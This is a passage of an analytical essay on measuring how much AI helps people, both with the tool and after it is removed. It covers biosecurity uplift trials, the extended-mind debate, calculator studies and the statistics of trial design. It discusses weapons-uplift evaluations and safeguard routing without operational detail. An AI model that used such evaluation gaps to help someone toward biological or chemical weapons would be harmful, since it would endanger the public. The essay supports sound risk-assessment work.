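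The paper describes them as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. At 5 percent accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of

0.219 / (1 + 0.219) = 18 percent.

People with AI were right about three and a half times as often as people without it. Multiplying 5 percent by 4.16 would instead give about 21 percent.

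The exception among the eight sets was a long virology problem, on which people with AI averaged 0.53 and people without it averaged 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so AI gave no advantage in finding it. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this result.

Novices with AI often did worse than the AI did alone. On two of the sets, novices with AI scored 0.25 and 0.42, while the best model alone scored 0.49 and 0.61. This comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who couldn't know in advance which model would do best. Novices with AI clearly beat the best model on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 0.28 to its 0.21. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain some of their advantage.

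Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, and a fair test would give both groups the same amount.

People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. If deferring raised their scores, the best way to score well was to accept the AI's answers, though people who did this may also have learned the least from them.

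### Trials with experts

Developers test experts too, but usually very few of them. In Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but an average of three people is an unreliable baseline. In its biology trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario on paper, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The teams reported moderate to high uplift. The system card mentions no comparison group for this trial, so the teams had to estimate how they would have done without the model.

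Another exercise had a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all the teams with one. Anthropic suggests that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

That conclusion requires testing specialists and non-specialists both with and without AI, and the groups without AI are missing. If specialists and non-specialists would have scored about the same on this task without AI, there was no difference to nullify. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but this was also a judgement, not a measurement. Such estimates can be wrong, as in the METR trial, where experts predicted that AI would greatly speed up software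 developers but it slowed them down.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a similar exercise with five biologists. This time, the two specialist teams scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'. With so few teams, the change in ranking could easily be due to chance. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but none of them attempted it that way.

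Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it would save an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists whose ratings the card describes, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. These ratings are useful for describing how the model behaves, but such wide disagreement suggests that they depend a lot on the reviewer and the task.

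### Did anyone take the AI away?

None of these trials reports a test designed to show what people could do alone after practising with AI:

| Study | People | Who had AI | Test of retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | One group, for eight weeks | None reported |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | One group, on both attempts | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, programmers | 47 | One group, usually for one task | None reported |
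| Zhang and colleagues, non-scientists | 10 | Everyone, on alternate tasks | Later tasks without AI, but no reported analysis of learning |
| Anthropic, chemists | 10 | Seven of the ten | None reported |

Zhang's study of ten non-scientists came closest, because the participants switched between working with and without AI for two months. As in any crossover trial, carryover between conditions could have made the measured uplift too small or too large. No participant worked without AI throughout, so the data can't separate carryover from ordinary practice.

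The eight-week trial probably measured some learning but didn't isolate it. People who repeat a delicate task for weeks develop manual skill that they can use without a chatbot. The AI group may have succeeded at growing cells faster because they learned the technique sooner, or because they had better instructions at each attempt.

Active Site could have tested this by having everyone repeat one task without AI in the last week. The cell-growing task would have been the best choice, because 55 to 69 percent of people had completed it, which left room for scores to rise or fall. Using completion of all three core tasks would not have worked, because a completion rate of 5 percent has almost no room to fall. Even with the cell-growing task, a difference would have to be a little over 20 percentage points for a trial of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

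### Which gain matters for risk?

Assisted gain is the right measure for someone who will have the AI until the work is done. The same is true for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't take back the copies.

Retained gain matters when a developer can cut off access. Suppose 5 percent of people could complete a difficult laboratory project without ever having used AI, 15 percent could do it with AI throughout, and 9 percent could do it after practising with AI and then losing access. The assisted gain is 10 percentage points and the retained gain is 4. Cutting off access would therefore remove all 10 points for people who hadn't started, but only 6 for people who had already practised. If only 3 percent succeeded after losing access, people who had practised with AI would be less likely to succeed than if they had never used it.

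Thorough trials are too slow for commercial releases. The eight-week trial took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models appeared before it ended. In its essay on the trial, METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. METR limits this proposal to releases that developers can reverse to a meaningful degree.

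How reversible a release is depends partly on retained gain. Tighter safeguards can stop future help, but they can't erase what users have already learned. Releasing first and correcting later is much safer if the retained gain is near zero than if it is large. No trial so far has measured it, so nobody knows which is true.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The scientists presumably still know whatever they had learned before Anthropic blocked them.

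People often lose only part of their access to AI. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when Fable 5 gets a request in a sensitive area of biology, it passes the request to a different model, Opus 5. To measure how well people perform after such a switch, a trial would need to have them practise with the first model and then test them with the second. A trial that only compared the first model with no AI would not measure this.

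People who lose access to a chatbot may also still have notes of its explanations, and could perform much better with them than from memory. A realistic test of lost access would let participants use their notes, while a test of learning would not. Running both would show how much of their remaining ability depends on the notes.

Participants in the eight-week trial had laptops and smartphones in the laboratory, so they could usually consult the AI when something went wrong. But some work happens away from a screen, and someone who could consult the AI only beforehand would have to remember what it said and recognise problems alone. Their success would fall between the assisted and unassisted scores, and would depend more on what they had learned.

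### Novices or experts?

Most laboratory evidence is about novices, but *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay on the eight-week trial, argues that novices are the wrong people to study. It argues that uplift for experts matters more and will come first, because experts need less help to reach a dangerous level.

AI can add more successes among experts than among novices, even if it helps novices more in proportion. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a difficult project, and AI doubles that chance. On average, that adds one success. If AI raises the chance for each of 100 experts from 5 to 8 percent, it adds three on average, although each expert's chance is only 1.6 times what it was. But these totals depend on how many people in each group would try, which uplift trials don't measure.

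Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps people get more from AI. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In a trial that OpenAI published in 2024, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists' plans by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

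The crop-disease exercises seem to show the opposite, since non-specialists nearly matched specialists or beat them. But these non-specialists were biologists with doctorates, and they worked beside AI experts. General training in biology may be enough to recognise most of a model's mistakes. That would make specialist knowledge less important, but it would not make a beginner dangerous.

Experts and novices may also differ in how much of the gain they retain. An expert can connect a useful fact from AI to what she already knows and apply it later without help, while a novice may need the AI again at the next step. If so, cutting off access would hold back novices more than experts, but no trial has tested this.

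METR thinks trials with experts are necessary and should start soon, although experts are harder to recruit and success on a new research problem is harder to define. Laboratory trials with biology students would be an easier next step, because more participants would finish the tasks and a trial of the same size could detect smaller differences.

### When the AI does more of the work

Companies would like to use human trials to set an upper limit on risk, reasoning that if participants with AI can't do something, an attacker probably can't either. This argument works only if the participants use the AI about as well as an attacker would. In the eight-week trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models tested are also well over a year old.

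Zhang's results are a more basic problem for this argument. If the AI alone outscores people using it, people's scores in the trial can't be an upper limit on what someone could get from the AI, because a person who handed over the task would do better. The AI's own score isn't a safe upper limit either, since a skilled person might improve on it.

Researchers are now testing more of what AI can do without a person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an outside evaluation that used harmless organisms to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents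 can recreate specialised biology software from limited published information. If they can, withholding the software would offer less protection.

None of these tests replaces a trial with people in a real laboratory. Simulations leave out mistakes such as spilling a sample or misreading a label, and someone still has to do the physical work unless machines can do it. But human trials should now include a condition in which the AI plans the work and the person only follows its instructions, alongside the usual condition in which people decide how to use the AI.

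That condition could produce a very large assisted gain and almost no retained gain, because the person would have little reason to understand the plan. Cutting off access would then remove most of the added risk, unless the person could use another model of similar ability.

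## When does performance that depends on a tool count as competence?

Measuring a retained gain requires an unassisted test, but no test is completely unassisted. The nursing student can wear her glasses and use pen and paper during her test. If the sums she does on paper count as her own skill, it may seem arbitrary to call her work with a chatbot borrowed competence. The most influential argument for this objection comes from the philosophy of mind.

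### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the mind takes about a second, while doing it with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, most people would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

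They admit that a player would do worse without the button, but so would a player who lost part of her brain. This directly challenges the idea of borrowed competence, because a drop in performance when a tool is removed shows that the performance depended on the tool, but can't show that the tool wasn't part of the person.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

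Clark and Chalmers give four reasons why Otto's notebook works like a memory. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, automatically believes what he reads there, and consciously accepted each fact at some point in the past. They consider the first three crucial but are unsure about the fourth.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource only has to be available in most situations where it is needed. Otto could lose his notebook, but they point out that Inga's memory also fails her when she is drunk or asleep. They would say that a pocket calculator someone always carried also meets this standard.

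### Does relying on a tool make it part of you?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of mistaking a cause of thinking for a part of it. They joke that, on his view, a pencil connected to a mathematician thinks that 2 + 2 = 4. Nerves make muscles contract without being part of them, and a notebook can likewise affect Otto's thinking without being part of it.

They want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves particular kinds of process, using representations whose meaning does not come from convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas Inga's memories don't depend on that kind of agreement.

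In his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark points out that a single neuron, like a notebook, doesn't think by itself. He is asking when a notebook becomes part of a larger system that does. He and Chalmers meant their conditions about access and trust to answer that question, and he adds that they never claimed ordinary tool use usually meets these conditions.

Adams and Aizawa also supported their view by citing tasks that brains could do and electronic devices could not, such as processing language, recognising faces in varied conditions and driving cars. AI systems now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still object that AI does these things by different processes, but their most persuasive examples no longer hold.

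Adams and Aizawa are right that relying on something doesn't make it part of you, though Clark and Chalmers never claimed that all reliance does. For a hospital or a school, the dispute matters less than it seems. Whether or not the notebook is part of Otto's mind, he can use it to get to the museum, and his family needs to know how he would manage without it.

### Is a chatbot like the notebook?

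In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That description now fits many people who use AI. Some software developers refuse to work without it, so they would probably meet the first condition.

Access is less certain. Most people carry a phone, but an exam board can ban phones and an AI company can close a user's account. According to New Scientist, Clark himself worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

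Trust is the hardest condition to apply to a chatbot, since it requires the user to accept the tool's information automatically. Otto has good reason to believe his notebook because he wrote it, but a chatbot's answers are new to its user. If the nursing student accepts them automatically, she meets the condition but repeats the AI's mistakes. Checking them makes her more competent, but it also makes the AI less like a part of her extended mind.

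People can be wrong to trust even their own notes. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers added a word to the typed list, volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. Similarly, an AI company can change what its users rely on by updating a model, and the users may not notice.

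Downes, who writes about online learning, quotes Clark as expecting people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI. An assistant that stores a nurse's own notes is closer to Otto's notebook than one that works out the dose for her, which is more like a colleague. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's accountant could hold some of that person's beliefs, but having an excellent accountant does not make someone good at accounting. The notebook argument is about what Otto believes, while skill seems to require that the person do some of the work.

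Some philosophers who take the extended mind seriously have similar reservations about AI. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) places generative AI between a tool that extends the mind and a person's own intentions, and discusses the risk that creative ability will decline. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) argue that AI is likely to replace some of students' thinking. Accepting that minds can extend into tools therefore doesn't settle whether students should practise with AI.

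### What happened with calculators

Schools had a similar argument about calculators, and researchers tested it for decades. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart published a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 1969 to 1982. The studies compared pupils who used calculators in mathematics lessons with pupils who learned the same material without them. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) repeated the analysis with 53 newer studies.

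Both reviews separated studies that allowed calculators on the final test from studies that did not. Results with calculators are close to an assisted gain, and results without them are close to a retained gain:

| | Test with calculators | Test without calculators |
|---|---|---|
| **Hembree and Dessart** | Low- and average-ability pupils did better at computation and problem solving; high-ability pupils did better only at problem solving | Average pupils did better at both, except that fourth-graders did worse at computation; other pupils did about the same |
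| **Ellington** | Pupils of all ages and abilities did better at both | Problem solving improved in all grades; computation improved for low-ability pupils and average high-school students, and stayed about the same for the rest |

The fear that calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic was therefore mostly wrong. The fourth-grade result may be an exception. Pupils of nine or ten are still learning basic arithmetic, so a loss at that age is plausible, but this was one bad result among many comparisons and could be due to chance. Most of the studies in the first review were doctoral dissertations, so disappointing results are less likely to have gone unpublished.

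Ellington had too little evidence to say whether the gains lasted or transferred to other skills. Teachers in these studies had added calculators to traditional lessons, so pupils were still learning to work by hand. The Education Endowment Foundation likewise says in *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* that calculators help if teachers also teach mental methods. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, it recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day.

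A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a pupil with a chatbot can paste in the whole problem. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparing AI to a calculator works when AI carries out a procedure or looks something up, but misleads when AI does the reasoning that connects the parts of a task. This warning is useful, but the type of task may matter less than what the pupil is supposed to be learning, since a calculator also does all the work in a lesson on multiplication.

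### How often must the AI be available?

Clark and Chalmers' emphasis on reliable access suggests a practical rule. Suppose the nursing students will have AI on a proportion *p* of the occasions when they need it. On the earlier invented figures, their expected scores are:

practice with AI: 85*p* + 52(1 − *p*)

practice alone: 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*)

Practising with AI is better when 5*p* is greater than 8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 8/13 (about 62 percent). The 33-point drop when the AI is removed doesn't affect this choice, because students who practised alone would also use the AI whenever it was available.

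The threshold is only as reliable as the scores used to calculate it. It would be 29 percent if the loss without AI were 2 points instead of 8, and 74 percent if the loss were 14 points. There is no threshold if AI practice raises scores both with and without the tool, as it did for the trainees who judged lung scans.

It is also easy to overestimate *p*. A service that runs 99 percent of the time may still fail during a power cut, when nurses on a busy ward need it most.

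### When mistakes without the AI are costly

The simple rule treats a lost point as equally bad with or without the AI. But a nurse may be working without it in an emergency, when nobody has time to check her calculation. If each point lost without AI is *k* times as harmful, AI practice is better only when

*p* > 8*k* / (5 + 8*k*).

| Harm from a point lost without AI | AI must be available more than |
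|---|---|
| The same | 62% of the time |
| 3 times as great | 83% |
| 10 times as great | 94% |
| 100 times as great | 99.4% |

This is why borrowed competence is more worrying in a pilot than in an accountant, even if the autopilot rarely fails. Regular practice without the AI might reduce the loss and make the threshold easier to meet.

### When the person has to catch the AI's errors

Unassisted skill can matter even if the AI is always available. The AI alone scored 88 on the nursing school's test, so it got 12 of 100 questions wrong. Here is one way the students' scores with AI could have come about:

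| | Practised with AI | Practised alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Correct AI answers spoiled, out of 88 | 6 | 14 |
| Score with AI | 85 | 80 |

Students who practised with AI spoil eight fewer correct answers but miss three more AI errors, for a net gain of 5. Suppose a missed AI error does three times as much harm as a spoiled answer, perhaps because every nurse who relies on the same system repeats it. The advantage becomes 8 − (3 × 3) = −1, so practising alone is better even when *p* is 100 percent.

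The AI's error rate matters too. Students who had practised alone would score higher with AI than those who had practised with it if the AI was wrong on more than about 27 percent of questions. This assumes that students would keep correcting its wrong answers and spoiling its right ones at the same rates, and that all mistakes are equally bad. Better models are less likely to reach that error rate on routine problems, but people may then give them harder ones.

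### When one skill is needed to learn another

A student who can't work out a simple dose may struggle in next year's course on intensive care. Suppose each point of unassisted skill she lacks now costs her *v* points later, whether or not she has AI by then. The 8-point loss then has an additional cost of 8*v*, and AI practice is better only when

*p* > 8(1 + *v*) / 13.

If *v* is 0.25, the threshold rises from 62 to 77 percent. If *v* is 0.625 or more, AI practice is never better, no matter how reliable the AI is.

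Some evidence from mathematics supports this kind of dependence. Vanderbilt University (2008) describes an experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz in which the effect of a calculator depended on how much pupils already knew. Those who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers themselves. This supports learning the basics before using the tool. But a single experiment on multiplication can't show which nursing skills are basic in this sense, and nobody has measured *v* for them.

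### Who needs which measure?

An employer deciding whether to adopt AI at all should start with the assisted gain, because the alternative is no AI during either practice or work. In the nursing example, staff gain 25 points when the AI is available and lose 8 when it isn't, so adopting it raises the average score if *p* is above 24 percent. The 62 percent threshold applies to deciding how to train staff who will get the AI anyway. The employer also needs the removal drop to plan for outages, and the AI's score on its own to check whether staff improve its work.

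A school needs to know the retained gain, preferably measured by a delayed test with unfamiliar problems, because it can't predict which tools its pupils will have in 20 years and will build later lessons on what they know now. Using AI well is also worth learning, so the school should give some tests with AI and compare pupils who practised with it against those who didn't.

A licensing body decides whether a particular person is safe to practise, so it needs that person's scores, not the effect of AI practice on them. If a nurse must score at least 55 without AI to be safe, one who scores 52 should fail, even if AI practice raised her score from 45. One who scores 82 should pass, even if she would have reached 90 by practising without AI. The body should also test nurses with the AI they will use at work, and include some wrong advice from the AI to see whether they catch it.

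For a risk assessor, *p* is the chance that a would-be attacker still has access to the AI when he needs it. In the earlier example of a difficult laboratory project, the assisted gain was 10 percentage points and the retained gain was 4. If half of the people who practised with AI lose access to it, the expected increase is 7 points.

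## How can one trial measure both kinds of gain?

One trial can provide the different measures that employers, schools and risk assessors need if every participant takes tests both with and without the AI. Suppose several insurance companies want to teach their junior analysts logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other facts. An analyst might use it to estimate how a price rise affects the chance that a customer cancels a policy.

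The companies randomly assign the analysts to three groups. One group gets an AI assistant that explains the method, writes the code and interprets the results on request. Another gets the same model, instructed to give hints but no solutions. The comparison group has a textbook, the software manual and a search engine with its AI answers switched off. Both AI groups also have these materials.

| When | What everybody does |
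|---|---|
| Week 0 | Answers questions about past AI use and expected scores, then takes a pretest without AI |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Practises for 24 supervised hours |
| Week 7, Monday | Takes a test without AI |
| Week 7, Tuesday | Takes a similar test with the AI that answers |
| Week 11 | Takes another test without AI, ending with one new type of problem |

Everyone practices for the same amount of time, and analysts who finish early get more problems. That way, a group can't fall behind just because using the AI let its members stop sooner, as may have happened with the Brazilian business students who used ChatGPT.

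Participants take the pretest and answer the questions before random assignment, because their answers might change once they know their group. The pretest should have at least 20 problems, since a skilled analyst could do badly on three or four through bad luck.

The new type of problem uses data deliberately chosen to include as many cancelled policies as continuing ones. Cancellations are much rarer in real life, so the analyst has to adapt the method or her predicted chances of cancellation will be far too high. The researchers also run the AI alone on every test about 20 times, because its answers vary.

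### Why the test without AI comes first

If the comparison group had access to the AI on Monday, its members could watch it solve similar problems and would no longer have learned without it. A test without AI or feedback distorts the results of the next test less.

With this order, Tuesday's scores include whatever people gained from taking a similar test the day before, so the assisted gain and the removal drop will both look slightly too large. The retained gain is unaffected because it compares two Monday scores. To allow for differences in difficulty between the two versions of the test, half of each group takes version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday, and the other half does the reverse.

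The comparison group also spends about an hour with the AI during Tuesday's test, before the final test. That is little compared with 24 hours of practice, but to check whether it affects the final scores, a random half of each group could take the assisted test after the final one instead.

Participants should know before practice starts when the tests are and which ones forbid AI. Suddenly removing the AI can disrupt people's work, and researchers could mistake that disruption for a failure to learn. But an analyst who expects to work without AI in week 7 may ask it for more explanations and less finished code. The trial then estimates how AI affects people who are trying to learn, which suits a training course. A company worried about staff who never expect to lose the AI would need a surprise test.

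### How many analysts?

A trial has 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent threshold when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman (2018) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two groups of *n* people, with scores measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*). Setting 2.8 × √(2/*n*) equal to *d* gives

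*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect to detect | People per group | Per group, allowing for 20% dropout | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.4 | 98 | 123 | 369 |
| *d* = 0.2 | 392 | 490 | 1,470 |

The insurers should plan for 0.2, because several retained gains or losses in the student trials were about that size. Few companies have 1,470 junior analysts, so several would need to run the trial together.

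A good pretest reduces the number of people the trial needs. If pretest scores correlate at 0.6 with later scores, adjusting for them removes 0.6², or 36 percent, of the variance in later scores. The trial then needs 251 people per group instead of 392, and 942 in total after allowing for dropout.

Ayoola and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold, a *p*-value below 0.005, for new claims about AI's effects. This raises the required sample size by about 70 percent, from 98 to 167 per group for an effect of 0.4.

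### Why an interaction needs more people

The trial can also show whether people who practised with AI benefit more from using it on the test, which is the interaction in the nursing example. Measuring this with different people in each of the four conditions would take a much larger sample.

Suppose *N* people split evenly into two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. The standard error of the difference is

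√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the chance errors of four averages, each from only *N*/4 people:

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a simple difference, and halving it takes four times as many people. Detecting a simple difference of 0.4 takes 196 people in total, so detecting an interaction of 0.4 takes 784.

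Interactions are often smaller than that. In a 2023 explanation of the same result, Gelman treats an interaction half the size of the average effect as a reasonable starting assumption, which raises the total to 16 times 196, or 3,136. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required total likewise quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624. The factor of 16 depends on how much the effect differs between conditions, so *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 shapes of interaction. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a two-group study with 100 people, which would need 800 to test whether a second condition reduces the effect by 70 percent.

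A trial that is too small can also produce an exaggerated result. Gelman calculates that when a trial has 10 percent power to detect an interaction, the estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

The insurers can avoid much of this increase in sample size because every analyst takes both tests. If scores vary equally on the two tests and have a correlation of *r*, the interaction needs 2(1 − *r*) times as many people per group as a simple difference of the same size. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs the same number. But *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reported a correlation of −0.31 between assisted and unassisted scores. With that correlation, the interaction would need 2.6 times as many. The insurers should therefore measure the correlation in a pilot before they set the sample size.

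### When people leave

Recruiting 490 people to finish with 392 protects the trial's power, but it doesn't prevent bias from who drops out. Suppose AI practice makes no difference, and both groups would average 60 without AI if everyone stayed. The weakest fifth of each group would average 40 and the rest 65. If only the weakest fifth of the comparison group drops out, that group's average rises to 65 while the AI group's stays at 60, so the measured retained gain is −5 instead of 0. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but leave this bias in place.

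Dropout can bias the results even when both groups lose the same share of people. Each group might lose a fifth of its members, but the AI group might lose its strongest analysts because they are bored.

People who are used to AI may be especially likely to drop out of a group that has to work without it. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The analysts can still quit, but they can't hold back tasks as some of those developers did, because everyone gets the same ones.

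The companies should therefore recruit only analysts who agree in advance to join any of the three groups, and report how many refuse. Analysts who object to a group would then leave before random assignment, which limits whom the results apply to, rather than afterwards, when losing them could bias the comparison. Analysts who stop practising should still be paid to take the tests, and the researchers should count them in their original group. The comparison group could get the AI as a reward for staying, but only after week 11.

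Some scores will still be missing. The researchers can check how much this matters by filling in the lowest possible score for everyone missing from one group and the highest for everyone missing from the other. On a 100-point test, this can move the difference between the groups by about 20 points if 20 percent of each group is missing, and by about 5 points if 5 percent is.

### Excluding weak performers

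Researchers' own exclusions can cause the same bias, and probably did in Liu and colleagues' first fraction experiment. The loss after using AI was 0.45 standard deviations in that experiment and 0.20 in the second, though the exclusions may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up designed to detect a loss of 0.45 would need 78 people per group, which is too few to reliably detect a loss of 0.20, since that takes 392.

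Excluding people based on a pretest is much safer because the AI can't have affected their scores. When Liu and colleagues looked only at people in the second experiment who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group still solved fewer of the final problems (78 percent, compared with 85), so the loss was evidently not confined to people who struggled with basic fractions.

The insurers should set any minimum pretest score before the trial starts, and apply it before assigning anyone to a group. They should keep slow learners in the analysis, since slow learning may be an effect of the AI.

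### When people cheat

Cheating can push the measured retained gain in either direction. If 15 percent of the comparison group practises with AI at home, a true loss of 8 points will look like a loss of 6.8. If 10 percent of the AI group secretly uses AI on Monday's test and each of them gains 30 points, the group's average rises by 3 points, which hides some of the loss. Supervised tests without internet access would prevent most of the second problem. AI use at home is harder to prevent, but asking participants about it after the final test, with a promise of no penalty, would give at least a rough estimate of it.

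Assigning everyone in an office to the same group would make analysts less likely to pass the AI's explanations to the comparison group, but as with whole classes, the trial would need more people. With ten analysts per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, it would need 45 percent more (9 × 0.05).

### Three possible results

Suppose everyone averages 30 on the pretest and the AI alone scores 84 on the week 7 tests. Here are three ways the trial could turn out, in invented points out of 100:

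| Practised with | Without AI, week 7 | With AI, week 7 | Without AI, week 11 | New problem, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less learning:** AI that answers | 52 | 86 | 45 | 28 |
| **Less learning:** AI that hints | 61 | 84 | 55 | 36 |
| **Less learning:** ordinary materials | 60 | 80 | 54 | 35 |
| **Fading gain:** AI that answers | 68 | 87 | 54 | 35 |
| **Fading gain:** AI that hints | 66 | 85 | 60 | 41 |
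| **Fading gain:** ordinary materials | 60 | 80 | 54 | 35 |
| **Skill with the tool:** AI that answers | 60 | 88 | 54 | 35 |
| **Skill with the tool:** AI that hints | 60 | 81 | 54 | 35 |
| **Skill with the tool:** ordinary materials | 60 | 80 | 54 | 35 |

With a standard deviation of 20 points and 251 people finishing in each group, differences between groups on the main tests would have a 95 percent interval of about 3 points either way, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

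In the "less learning" result, the AI that answers has an assisted gain of 26 points and a retained gain of −8. The loss remained four weeks later, so the shock of losing the AI probably doesn't explain it. These analysts did learn, rising from 30 to 52, but less than the comparison group. The companies could train people with hints and give them the AI that answers once they start work. Those people would score about 2 points lower when the AI is available and 9 points higher when it isn't.

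The "fading gain" result shows why the trial needs a delayed test. A company that stopped the trial in week 7 would choose the AI that gives answers, because that AI's users are 8 points ahead of the comparison group. By week 11 that lead is gone, while analysts who practised with hints are still 6 points ahead and also do better on the new problem. The researchers should ask what everyone worked on between weeks 7 and 11, in case one group used the method more.

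In the last result, the only skill the tests detect from practising with AI is using the AI. The assisted gain is 28 points, but the comparison group gains 20 just from having the AI on Tuesday. The other 8 come from practising with the AI that answers. Analysts who practised with it score 4 points higher than the AI alone, while the comparison group scores 4 points lower. That would be a good reason to practise with AI in a job where it is always available.

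### What the published guidance requires

Ayoola and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for AI trials, none of which requires an unassisted test after practice with AI, or a delayed test. The closest is their guideline on harms, which requires researchers to decide in advance how they will look for problems such as skill loss and over-reliance. Ayoola and colleagues note there that some harms may appear only after long use or once the tool is gone, but a researcher could probably satisfy the guideline with a questionnaire instead of a test. In a separate list of threats, they warn that a test straight after a two-hour session can't show whether effects last for weeks.

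The insurers' trial follows many of the other guidelines, including random assignment, a baseline test and the same scoring for every group. The guideline to name a single primary outcome is harder to follow because the trial is designed to measure two gains. The best primary outcome is the retained gain in week 11 for the AI that answers, compared with ordinary materials. This gain is likely to be smaller than the assisted gain, so a trial large enough to detect it should also detect the assisted gain.

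The 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover only reports of benchmarks. An appendix adds preliminary advice on human trials, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. It warns that AI's effect on learning may be very different over days than over weeks or months, and that long studies may not be feasible before a model's release. It recommends reporting how researchers chose the task and participants, what AI training the participants had, and what the trial has enough statistical power to show. It doesn't recommend testing participants after taking the AI away.

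The trial could usefully borrow the benchmark criterion that developers should state what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this before seeing the data. For example, the insurers could commit in advance to stop using the answer-giving AI for training if its users are at least 4 points behind in week 11.

Companies may fall short of a published standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

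A short addition to both sets of guidance would make trials much easier to interpret. For every score, researchers should report whether people had AI during practice, whether they had it on the test, and how long before the test they last used it.

### Cost and newer models

Each analyst spends about 30 hours on the trial, including 24 hours of practice. Paying 942 analysts would cost about $1.4 million at $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second trial, or $4.2 million at $150 an hour, the rate in its first. These figures leave out researchers, graders and software. But the insurers would have to train their analysts anyway, so the trial may add only the wages for six hours of testing, or about $280,000 at the lower rate.

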